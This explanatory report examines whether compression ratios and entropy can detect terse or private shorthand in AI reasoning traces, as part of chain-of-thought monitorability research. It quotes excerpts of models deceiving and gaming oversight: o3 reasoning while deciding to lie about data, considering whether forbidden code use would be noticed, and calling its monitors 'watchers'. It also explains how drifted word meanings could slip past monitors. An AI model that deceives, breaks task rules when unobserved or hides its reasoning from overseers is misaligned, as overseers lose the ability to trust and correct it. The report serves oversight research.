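# Compression ratios and entropy as measures of shorthand in AI reasoning traces

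## What compression and entropy numbers measure in reasoning text

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. Current reasoning models write one before they reply; OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example. A trace for a single puzzle can run to thousands of words. Some traces read like ordinary working notes. Others have become terse, with clipped phrases and missing connectives, or strange, with words used in senses that no dictionary gives.

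Compression ratios and entropy come from information theory, the mathematics of how predictable a message is and how briefly one can record it. Researchers now calculate both for reasoning traces because they take little computation and can change when a model's prose turns into shorthand. They measure repetition and predictability. It is much less clear whether they can also show that a human reader no longer knows how to decode what the model writes.

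### How training leaves the wording free

Models acquire much of their reasoning ability through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, and the model writes a trace and then an answer. A program compares the answer with the correct one, but nothing grades the trace. Training then makes the successful outputs more likely.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this into a formula (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, is their name for this kind of training). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Over many attempts at a problem $x$ with correct answer $y$, a model $\pi$ therefore earns on average

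$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

where $z$ stands for a trace and the sum runs over every trace the model might write. The sum adds up all the routes to the right answer, and the wording of any one route drops out. Two models that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one writes textbook English and the other writes fragments. Supervised fine-tuning works differently: there the model learns to reproduce worked examples, wording included, and pays a penalty for departing from them. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning puts a fixed ceiling on how far a model can move from human language, and that outcome-based reward puts none. (Their measure of distance is KL divergence, the extra bits one pays for using the wrong code.)

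The missing ceiling means that the reward permits drift, but Sullivan and Koller stress that the reward does not cause drift by itself. They point to work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, and they hypothesise that drift is a by-product of having to discover new behaviour. Their experiments fit this, though they tested only grade-school arithmetic problems on models that are tiny by current standards (1 to 1.5 billion parameters). Two of the three models had to learn the task and drifted. The third mostly had to learn to stop after its first answer, and it showed almost no drift.

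Unconstrained wording does not necessarily become shorthand. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much text models use per correct answer, reports that weaker models often hit their length limit while repeating themselves. A measure of wording therefore has to account for changes toward repetition as well as toward shorthand.

### Why people want to read the trace

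A reasoning trace can show what a model is trying to do before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models which reason in human language give overseers an opportunity to watch for the intent to misbehave. It adds that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

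*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a chain of five conditions for monitorability, and readability is only one of them. The trace must exist and the model must need it for complex reasoning; it must be in readable human language; it must reflect the computation the model actually performed; a monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it; and it must add something that the model's actions do not already show. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that several open models failed the readability condition, writing nonsensical phrases in their reasoning and then returning to coherent prose for the final response.

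The conditions can fail separately. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that its Gemini 4 Argon model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of past models, although the text remains legible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they scale, based on two other proxies, which are how well a model performs with no written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. A model could become harder to monitor by both measures while every sentence in its trace stayed plain English. A number computed from the wording is relevant to the readability condition but gives very little evidence about the other four.

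### The terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary.

Entropy is the average unpredictability of the next symbol, in bits, under a stated probability model. Suppose a text uses only four symbols, and the next one is A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C or D an eighth of the time each. A symbol with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so A carries 1 bit, B carries 2, and C and D carry 3 each. The average is

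$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 + 0.125 \times 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits.}$$

Four equally likely symbols have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four symbols. Entropy depends heavily on the probability model, so the same English page has a much higher entropy under a table of letter frequencies than under a model that uses the preceding paragraph. For reasoning traces, the probabilities usually come from the language model itself. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the entropy of that distribution measures how uncertain the choice was.

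Redundancy is the part of a text that one could predict from the rest, again under a stated model. In the four-symbol example it is $1 - 1.75/2$, or 12.5%. Other work on reasoning models uses the word differently. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) looks only at correctly solved problems and counts as redundant the share of the trace that the model did not need to reach its answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a step as more redundant the more closely it resembles an earlier step in meaning. A trace that repeats an argument in different words is redundant in both of these senses but may have little predictive redundancy. A long multiplication written out in a rigid layout could have high predictive redundancy and little of the other two kinds.

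The compression ratio is a practical measure of predictive redundancy. In this report, it is compressed size divided by original size, so a higher ratio means less repetition. A trace of 10,000 bytes that shrinks to 2,500 has a ratio of 0.25. Kaiser and colleagues use this definition with zlib, a general-purpose compressor that replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier ones, and they cap the value at 1 (the compressor's fixed overhead can make a very short text grow). *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same fraction and suggests gzip. Papers that divide the other way would report 4 instead of 0.25, so readers need to invert those figures before comparing results. Plain English text normally takes 8 bits per character, so a ratio of 0.25 comes to 2 bits per character. That figure usually overstates the entropy under a better model,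 because compressors like zlib exploit only some of the patterns in a language.

Information density is information per token or per character, and a density figure is meaningful only if the unit and the model are specified. Kaiser and colleagues multiply a trace's length in tokens by its compression ratio to estimate its "signal". By this measure, 8,000 tokens at a ratio of 0.2 contain 1,600 tokens of signal, and 2,000 tokens at 0.5 contain 1,000. The second trace is denser but contains less signal in total. The measure can overstate how much useful information a trace contains, because random characters compress less than ordinary prose and so count as denser text.

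### Repetition, terseness and a shared code

An invented example shows how a sentence is shortened and why little can be concluded from its final length. Character counts include spaces and punctuation, and each number counts as a word.

| Version | Text | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | There are 48 apples and 6 boxes, so each box must hold 8 apples. | 64 | 14 |
| Shorthand | 48 apples, 6 boxes: 8 each. | 27 | 6 |
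| Private shorthand | 48 vistas, 6 looms: 8 wane. | 27 | 6 |

The shorthand drops more than half of the characters and words, and almost any reader can restore them. The private version is exactly as short, but the writer uses "vistas" for apples, "looms" for boxes and "wane" for each without explaining these substitutions to anyone. A reader might guess from the numbers that someone divided 48 by 6, but couldn't work out anything else.

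People may compute a compression ratio on a reasoning trace to learn whether the text is repetitive, whether it is terse, or whether the reader shares its code. The ratio measures repetition directly. If a model writes the same full sentence twice in a row, the compressor stores the second copy as a short reference to the first, and the ratio falls. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies zlib to reasoning text from several frontier models and describes the ratio as "a coarse measure of textual redundancy".

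The compression ratio reflects terseness only in part. In a long trace of full sentences, stock phrases such as "there are" and "so each" repeat often and compress very well. A model that stops writing them removes the most compressible part of its text, so the ratio tends to rise. But shorthand can also be formulaic. A thousand terse lines in the pattern "48 apples, 6 boxes: 8 each" would compress well. The ratio also rises for reasons unrelated to leaving words out, such as when a trace fills up with unrelated figures or gibberish. A higher ratio is a reason to suspect shorthand, but someone still has to read the text to confirm it.

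A compression ratio does not directly measure whether a reader shares the writer's code. If a model consistently writes "vistas" for "apples" throughout a long trace, the compressed size hardly changes, because every repeat stays where it was, but the reader can no longer follow the trace. More generally, the ratio depends on the text and the compressor, whereas a shared code depends on the text and the reader, so it can differ between readers of the same trace. Luo and colleagues gave the compact traces of GPT-6 Astra to other models. The stronger models used them with little apparent loss, while the weaker ones sometimes failed to produce an answer that the trace already contained, even though the compression ratio was the same for both.

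Human readers differ in the same way. Some traces switch between English and Chinese, and Sullivan and Koller doubt that this counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. A reader who knows both languages may find such a trace perfectly clear. A compression ratio alone therefore can't show that people can no longer follow a trace. That claim needs other evidence, such as a change in the ratio while the tasks stayed the same, or worse performance by actual readers. Sullivan and Koller could not write down the probability distribution of human language, so they used three small instruction-tuned models as readers, gave them partial traces, and recorded how often they could guess the eventual answer.

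### Why a cheap number appeals

The alternatives to compression and entropy are slower and need another model to process the traces, so the score changes with the choice of model. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which a language model assigns after calibration against human ratings. Google DeepMind already reports legibility this way. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests whether a weaker model can finish a problem from a partial trace.

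Computing a compression ratio takes a few lines of code and requires no model, judge or labels. The same text gives the same ratio every time under the same compressor and settings. Kaiser and colleagues could include 142,800 traces from twelve models in their diagnostics, and a developer could in principle do the same for all of its traffic. Token entropy takes almost as little compute for whoever runs the model, because the model already calculates the token probabilities as it generates the text. An outsider who has only the text must run another model over it, which gives that model's entropy instead.

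Counting words would take even less computation, but a word count doesn't measure repetition. *Constraint-Rectified Training* compares two methods for shortening a model's reasoning that produce responses of about the same average length, and finds that one method's output is markedly less redundant.

Compression ratios are also practical for companies that keep their traces secret, because a company could publish an average ratio without releasing any of the reasoning. Outsiders could not then check the ratio, a problem that Davies and Bearman raise about every score of this kind.

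The main argument against relying on a compression ratio is that it is only a proxy for readability. Davies and Bearman scored 21 candidate indicators for usefulness and feasibility, and two candidates for the readability condition tied at 18 points: the legibility rating, and a measure of how much the trace covers and how wordy it is. They chose the rating because it measures readability directly, while wordiness is a proxy. A compression ratio is still useful for coverage, since a developer that can grade only a small sample could compress every trace and send those with unusual ratios to the grader.

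## Published excerpts of terse and strange reasoning

Most of what outsiders know about strange wording in OpenAI's models comes from short excerpts in papers and evaluation reports. The best known are from o3 and its successor GPT-5, both released in 2025. Users of Anthropic's Claude models have collected examples of a different style, which they call Claudish.

### OpenAI's o3

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a paper on catching models that scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The paper includes parts of o3's reasoning traces. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, an essay on how hard such traces have become to read, opens with a passage that o3 wrote while deciding to lie about scientific data. It contains this phrase:

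> We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions

These are all English words, but they don't make sense together when read in the ordinary way. "Disclaim" appears twice in a row without an object, and nothing indicates what the illusions are. According to the essay, words such as "overshadows" and "illusions" seem to change meaning between contexts.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an OpenAI post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, contains excerpts from an earlier version of o3, before its safety training. These are less strange. In one test, the instructions forbade the model to use code for its calculations, and it considered whether anyone would notice: "But Myself (analysis channel) is internal". The analysis channel is where an OpenAI model's reasoning appears. The capitalized "Myself" seems to refer to whoever writes there,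 though readers of these traces disagree about that. The model then calls its use of code "parted of conversation", presumably for "part of". A patient reader can work out most of the passage.

The same post describes a change that is much harder to see, in which the model began to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it outside the task's scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked these words through successive versions of the model in five test environments. As training went on, the model used them more often, and more of the uses had the new meaning. Comparing a trace's word frequencies with those of ordinary web text reveals words like "disclaim", but it took extensive manual review to spot the new uses of "watchers" and the others, because they appear in normal English sentences.

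### GPT-5 and "marinade"

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published several excerpts from GPT-5's traces in its evaluation of the model. Sullivan and Koller reprint one as an example of illegible reasoning. It begins:

> Wanted ' ". Ok. But forging above ' ". Ear illusions. Better: We'll ' ".

Stray quotation marks stand where a noun or a verb should be, and the surrounding words give no clue to what is missing.

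In another excerpt, GPT-5 was improving a program that asks a weaker model to solve coding problems. It listed the changes in clipped but clear sentences, then wrote: "Now we also must ensure marinade: 'calls openai gpt-3.5-turbo-0125'". METR saw "marinade" many times in the traces and could not determine what it meant.

One user asked GPT-5 in a separate conversation what it had meant by "marinade". It replied that the word was its shorthand for a hard requirement that must be built into the solution, which fits the sentence well. Another user asked a similar question several times and got various unrelated answers, including "let this soak in". In a new conversation the model has only the quoted sentence to go on, so it may be guessing from context as a human reader would.

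Human readers can misjudge these words too. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's post suggests instead that "Redwood" has become a word for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five test environments, o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

### Claudish

Claudish appears in the messages that Claude models write for their users, especially when they work as coding agents. It is direct evidence about the models' prose and only indirect evidence about their reasoning traces. slhck.info (2026), a blog by a frustrated user, tentatively credits the term to Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, and gives this example:

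> Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link

A programmer might infer that a frozen "study" could block a link and that Claude proposes some limit to prevent this, but someone outside the project would not know what a study is or what the limit applies to.

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a Claudish-to-English translator, says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that Claude packs compact technical terms such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" into very concise statements about complicated relationships. The terms already existed, but Claude uses them with a new frequency and in new combinations. Deng says that people who become familiar with the style can understand it immediately, and that he now catches himself using it. Readers can therefore learn this style, at least in part, though nobody has reported learning to read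 "Ear illusions".

Claudish can be longer than plain English. Sullivan and Koller print a sample from Deng's translator: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." The plain version is "Only owners can merge." Merging and landing both mean adding a change to the shared code, so Claude states the same rule twice and uses 43 characters instead of 22.

Other examples do save space. *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, a post on LessWrong (a forum popular with AI safety researchers), collects sentences in which Claude treats files, tests and tasks as characters. One of them, "The run day speaks first", means roughly that one task takes priority over others. Claude's sentence is five words long and the plain translation is 20, but even the translation doesn't identify the task, which only someone who had followed the conversation would know.

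### How typical the excerpts are

People publish excerpts because they are odd. In one LessWrong discussion, a contributor guessed that outsiders were seeing the strangest one in a thousand. Others cited counts from the Apollo and OpenAI paper showing that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's traces as in web text, and that the unusual words were more common on difficult science questions than in the tests for scheming. One of the paper's researchers added that the team had nearly always printed randomly chosen examples beside the selected ones. The contributor withdrew the guess but pointed out that the published excerpts were still a selection.

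I think both were right, but about different quantities. The counts show that o3 used certain words very often, but they don't measure what share of traces or sentences a careful reader would fail to understand.

The words "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" occur in both o3's and GPT-5's traces, so the excerpts from these models are not two independent cases. Forum contributors suggest that OpenAI built both models on the same base model, or trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning. Either would explain the shared vocabulary. One contributor who had read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other families found nothing comparably strange in them.

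### Rival explanations

Some readers compare the odd traces to a person's private notes. The most detailed case for this comes from a LessWrong writer who gave logic puzzles to DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Its traces began in nearly complete sentences and then lost verbs and even spaces. This shorthand did not seem to save tokens, although DeepSeek had penalised long traces during training. "Dog" takes one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. The writer concluded that the model was imitating how people jot things down. Some traces even contained a typing error that people make in Chinese when they choose the wrong character for a sound.

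The main reply was that o3's reasoning is different, since people do not write "disclaim disclaim" in their notes. Others accepted the comparison to private notes but were not reassured, because a person's notes can be unreadable to everyone else. A commenter on *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors* suggested that Claudish may suit a model that has to finish a problem in one working session, whereas a mathematician's terminology has to remain usable through months of interruptions.

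**Filler.** On this account, the odd words have no meaning now, whether or not they once had a use. The best evidence for it is an informal experiment. A forum contributor gave o3 a string of words it often uses ("marinade parted illusions overshadow" and so on) and asked it to think until it had figured them out. The model tried first letters, word lengths and a simple cipher, and concluded that the phrase was probably nonsense. It then looped on those same words, writing one 14-word sequence 14 times before it broke off, and never connected the puzzle with its own behaviour.

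A researcher on the o3 study objected that a model may use a word while reasoning and still be unable to explain it when asked about it. He thought the long identical loops almost certainly served no purpose, but that at least some uses of the odd words certainly did. "Watchers", for example, clearly has a meaning. Jose's study is also evidence that illegible reasoning is not just filler, since removing the illegible passages made the models considerably less accurate.

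Generating tokens takes time and money, so developers have reason to reward shorter traces. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* argues that a model can then do more of the work in the computation before each token and write down less. The model's traces would look clipped because it no longer needed to write out the easy steps. This explanation fits the more ordinary GPT-5 excerpts, and perhaps the compact traces of GPT-6 Astra. It cannot explain o3's loops, which make a trace longer.

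**Damage from training.** *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, another forum post, claims that training had clearly optimised o3's reasoning to be illegible to "the watchers". A commenter disagreed, noting that a comparison of model families had found o3 more monitorable than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces many people considered clean and readable. The commenter preferred an explanation from Schoen, who has seen o3's traces at several stages of training. Schoen thinks the most likely cause is the supervised fine-tuning in OpenAI's safety training. The effect would then be accidental, rather than the result of punishing the model for what its reasoning reveals.

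Traces from before the safety training support part of this explanation. Repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer at that stage, but "watchers" and "Myself" were already in use. Safety training may therefore have produced the repetition, while the earlier reinforcement learning changed the words' meanings. Sullivan and Koller's ceiling on drift does not rule this out, since they say a supervised run may drift further than an outcome-based run on the same task.

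The remaining dispute is whether outcome-based training produces odd language unless developers prevent it. Those who think so cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model that DeepSeek trained without worked examples of reasoning. Its output mixed languages and was hard to read, and DeepSeek added further training to correct this. They suspect that other companies' readable traces also reflect some pressure on the wording. Critics replied that no observation could count against this argument, because any clear trace can be attributed to hidden countermeasures. They also noted that OpenAI applied pressure to o3's traces and made them worse. I find the critics' logical objection persuasive, but outsiders know too little about how each company trains its models to settle the question.

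### What each account predicts for compressibility

The explanations imply different changes in the compression ratio. Suppose an ordinary trace of 10,000 one-byte characters compresses to 3,500 bytes, a ratio of 0.35.

The 14-word sequence in o3's loop has 126 characters including spaces, so 14 copies come to 1,764. After the first copy, zlib can reproduce up to 258 characters with a reference of two or three bytes, so the whole loop compresses to roughly 100 bytes. Scattered filler would take more space because each short run of words needs its own reference, but a word that recurs constantly still takes few bytes to store.

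As an example of omitted steps, suppose the model drops 3,000 characters of routine wording that accounted for only 600 of the compressed bytes. As an example of a word with a new meaning, suppose the model writes "watchers" instead of "graders" 40 times. The trace grows by 40 characters and its compressed size hardly changes, as when "vistas" stood for "apples".

| Change to the trace | Original size (bytes) | Compressed size (bytes) | Ratio |
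|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3,500 | 0.35 |
| Repeated filler added | 11,764 | about 3,600 | 0.31 |
| Easy steps omitted | 7,000 | 2,900 | 0.41 |
| "Watchers" replaces "graders" | 10,040 | about 3,500 | 0.35 |
| Filler added and easy steps omitted | 8,764 | about 3,000 | 0.34 |

In the bottom row, a trace that is both clipped and full of loops has almost the same ratio as the ordinary one, because the effects of clipping and looping nearly cancel. A single number can therefore fail to detect odd reasoning.

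Different kinds of private notes should affect the compression ratio differently. Abbreviations such as "Dg" remove characters that the compressor was already storing in few bits, so the ratio should rise, much as it does when a model omits steps. Private meanings for ordinary words should not change it. The choice of unit also matters, since DeepSeek's shorthand used fewer characters but more tokens. Because the shorthand appeared late, one ratio for the entire trace would average the two styles. Separate ratios for equal-sized portions would be more informative.

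The published excerpts are too short to test any of this. The GPT-5 passage above has fewer than 100 characters, so a compressor would find almost no earlier text to refer back to, and the ratio would be close to 1 whatever the words meant. Full traces of equal length would work much better. If Schoen is right about o3, the ratio should be lower for the released model than for the version before safety training, because the loops appeared between the two. The drift in "watchers" happened during the earlier reinforcement learning and should have barely changed the ratio.

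## What information theory says about sharing a code

Information theory measures how predictable a message is, not what it refers to, so a consistent change of vocabulary, such as o3's new use of "watchers", barely affects the compression ratio.

### Entropy without meaning

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, asked how briefly a sender can encode a message so that it can be reproduced at the other end of a line such as a telegraph wire. He granted that messages often mean something, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The line has to carry any message the sender might pick, so what matters is how many messages are possible and how likely each one is.

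Weaver concluded in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. He added that the engineering side of information theory may still have some bearing on meaning.

Shannon wanted a number $H$ for the uncertainty of a choice among outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and he set three conditions. Small changes in the probabilities should change $H$ only slightly. Among equally likely outcomes, more outcomes should give a larger $H$. If someone makes the choice in two stages, the uncertainties of the stages, weighted by how often each stage occurs, should add up to the same total. For example, choosing among outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to tossing a coin and then, half of the time, making a further choice with odds of two to one. Both come to 1.46 bits.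 Shannon proved that only one formula meets all these conditions, apart from the choice of unit:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy formula contains only probabilities. Swapping the probabilities of two outcomes puts the same terms in a different order, so $H$ stays the same. Shannon mentions this only in passing, as something obvious.

### How much of English a reader can predict

In 1948, Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting only patterns that extend over about eight letters. One of his methods was to delete letters from a text and have someone restore them. If a person can restore the text with half of its letters missing, the redundancy must be above half. He named Basic English and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* as the extremes of high and low redundancy. Basic English is a simplified form with a vocabulary of 850 words, and passages grow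 longer when translated into it. *Finnegans Wake* greatly enlarges the vocabulary.

Three years later Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, extended the estimate to longer stretches of text. His estimates fall as the model of English becomes more detailed:

| What the model of English uses | Entropy (bits per letter) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (26 equally likely letters) | 4.70 |
| Letter frequencies | 4.14 |
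| The preceding letter | 3.56 |
| The two preceding letters | 3.3 |
| Word frequencies | 2.62 |
| Patterns over about eight letters | 2.3 |
| Patterns over about 100 letters | about 1 |

Shannon had no frequency tables for groups of more than three letters, so for longer stretches he had a person predict the text. The person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the correct letter after each attempt. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, counting spaces. With 100 letters already in view, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From counts like these, Shannon calculated that the entropy lay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter and put the redundancy at roughly 75%. Guesses were generally somewhat less accurate for newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

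He also copied the passage out with a dash for every letter that the person had guessed correctly. The words "READING LAMP ON THE DESK" became:

> REA----------O------D---

Shannon argued that both versions contain the same information, because one can in principle recover the first from the second. To do this, a reader with the five letters and the dashes also needs either an identical twin of the guesser ("mathematically, not just biologically identical"), who would make the same guess at every dash, or a complete list of the guesser's predictions.

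Terse notes work similarly, since the writer leaves out what a reader with the same expectations would fill in. The 75% figure therefore applies to English as read by someone who knows it very well.

### What the wrong code costs

The earlier example of four symbols, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and an entropy of 1.75 bits, comes from Shannon's 1948 paper. He gives a code whose average length is exactly 1.75 bits per symbol, the lowest possible: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D.

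Now suppose that a text follows the probabilities $p$, but the reader's code suits a different set of probabilities, $q$. Each symbol costs $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, and it occurs with probability $p$. The average cost is the cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i}$$

Since $1/q_i$ equals $(1/p_i) \times (p_i/q_i)$, the logarithm splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i} + \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i} = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

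The first part is the entropy of the text, and the second is the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback Leibler information* gives a version for continuous quantities and the alternative name "informational divergence".

KL divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm of a positive number $t$ is at most $t - 1$, so

$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \sum_i p_i \left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i = 0.$$

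The KL divergence is the left-hand sum with its sign reversed and converted to bits. A reader with the wrong code therefore never needs fewer bits on average than a reader with the right one.

In the four-symbol example, let the writer reverse the probabilities while the reader keeps the old code:

| Symbol | Reader's code | Length (bits) | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
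| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The new text uses the same four probabilities in a different order, so its entropy is still 1.75 bits per symbol. The reader now pays

$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 2.625 \text{ bits,}$$

which is 0.875 bits more, and 0.875 is exactly the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. A reader who knew nothing about the frequencies could use a plain two-bit code for every symbol and pay only 2 bits, so the outdated code is worse than no knowledge at all. Someone who computed the entropy from the symbol counts alone would get 1.75 bits both times and see no change. Relabelling leaves the text's own entropy exactly as it was, and the whole of the extra cost falls on the reader.

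The order of the two distributions usually matters. Suppose a writer uses "graders" and "watchers" equally often, while the reader expects "graders" 99 times out of 100. A code built for the reader's expectations then needs an average of 2.33 extra bits for each of the writer's words. If the two distributions were swapped, it would need 0.92 extra bits. Sullivan and Koller put human language first in their measure of drift, so it measures the extra bits needed to encode human text with a code built for the model.

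### Changing the words of a sentence

The same thing happens with words. Here is an invented line from a reasoning trace, followed by a version with four of its words replaced:

> The grader reads the answer, and the answer must suit the grader.

> The walrus melts the carpet, and the carpet must tilt the walrus.

Both sentences have 65 characters and 12 words. In each, "the" occurs four times, two other words occur twice and four occur once. The entropy calculated from these counts is 2.585 bits per word for both.

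A compressor such as zlib works on strings of characters, but the result is nearly the same. In the first sentence "the answer" occurs twice, and in the second "the carpet" occurs twice at the same distance, so zlib's references back to the first copy take the same space. The compressed sizes can still differ slightly. zlib usually gives common characters shorter codes, so the letters of "carpet" may take more or less space than those of "answer" on their first appearance. Short strings also sometimes match by accident, such as the "an" in "answer" and "and", together with the space before it.

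These differences stay small however long the writer keeps using the new words, because zlib starts with no vocabulary and models the text only from what came earlier in it. Nothing in zlib indicates that graders are more likely than walruses to read answers. Shannon proved a general result of this kind in 1948. If a finite device can reverse an encoding exactly, the encoding does not change the source's entropy per unit of time.

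This result depends on the writer using the same word for the same thing each time. If the writer called the grader a walrus in one line, a lantern in the next and a harbour after that, the repeats would disappear and the compression ratio would rise. The ratio can therefore help detect a private vocabulary that keeps changing, but it is almost no help once that vocabulary is stable.

### Description length and the reader's background

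Entropy describes a source that could have produced many different texts. Someone who wants to judge a single trace needs a measure that applies to one text, and the standard one is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a text $x$ on a computer $U$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes the computer print $x$ and stop:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

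A million repetitions of one word and the first million digits of pi both have very low complexity, because a short program can print either one. Shannon had already used pi to make a similar point. A machine that computes its digits has an entropy of zero, and no channel is needed to transmit them, because the receiver can build a second machine. A general compressor cannot discover the program that generates the digits. It finds no useful patterns in them and needs at least about 3.32 bits per digit, as it would for random digits.

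No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. A compressor gives only an upper limit, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form one program that prints the text, and much shorter programs may exist.

The complexity also depends on the computer, because one machine may have built-in instructions that another lacks. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ (machines that can run any program, given suitable instructions), there is a constant $c$ such that, for every text $x$,

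$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes $U$ behave like $V$. Putting it in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ gives a program that prints $x$ on $U$, and the interpreter has the same length whatever $x$ is. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

The constant is negligible for a very long text, but for a short one it can be larger than the complexity itself. One could design a computer that prints a particular reasoning trace when its program is the single digit 0, and that handles any program starting with 1 by running the remaining digits as $U$ would. On this computer the trace has a complexity of one bit, and every other text has a complexity at most one bit higher than on $U$. The theorem still holds, but it gives no useful information about that trace.

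Shorthand is like a program, the full argument that the reader reconstructs is its output, and the reader's background knowledge is like the computer that runs it. The private shorthand "48 vistas, 6 looms: 8 wane." has 27 characters. The glossary an outsider would need ("vistas=apples looms=boxes wane=each") is longer, at 35 characters, but it would add only 0.35% to a trace of 10,000 characters.

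Three private words are an easy case. A model's shorthand might depend on much more of what it learned in training, and in the worst case the only complete glossary would be the model itself. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models that Sullivan and Koller trained, has over a billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up more than two gigabytes, over 200,000 times the size of a 10,000-character trace. Another language model may already have much of this background, and some models can read condensed text that people cannot. Nobody can measure the constant for a human reader, so the comparison with computers explains why short traces are hard to judge but does not provide a number.

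### Fluent sentences with changed meanings

Cross-entropy looks like a better tool than a compressor because it measures how predictable a trace is to a particular reader. The reader is usually a language model trained on human text, and the measure is the average of $\log_2(1/q)$ over the trace's tokens, where $q$ is the probability the model assigns to each token. Such a model contains a great deal of information about English, so the average should be much higher for "The walrus melts the carpet" than for "The grader reads the answer". It should also be high for the GPT-5 passage with "Ear illusions". A high average is a reason to look at the text, although unusual but correct notation may also produce one.

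A low cross-entropy is much weaker evidence that the reader shares the code. Suppose the writer of the four-symbol text swaps only C and D. Both have a probability of 1/8 and a three-bit code, so the cross-entropy stays at 1.75 bits and the KL divergence is zero. But the reader misreads every C and D, which make up a quarter of the text.

A writer could exchange many English words for one another with little effect on the number of bits a separate language model needs to encode the text. For example, a model might come to write "verified" when it means "looks plausible". That language model would still assign an ordinary probability to "I verified the total, so I will submit the answer". The only trace of the change might be that "verified" appears somewhat more often than in human writing. Someone monitoring the model would wrongly believe that it had checked the total.

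Sullivan and Koller give an example from one of their Llama models. The problem gives a price for grooming a dog, and in its trace the model confuses this with the cost of the dog itself, which the problem does not state. They interpret this as a change in what the model's terms refer to. But "the cost of the dog" is normal English, and a plain mistake would look the same.

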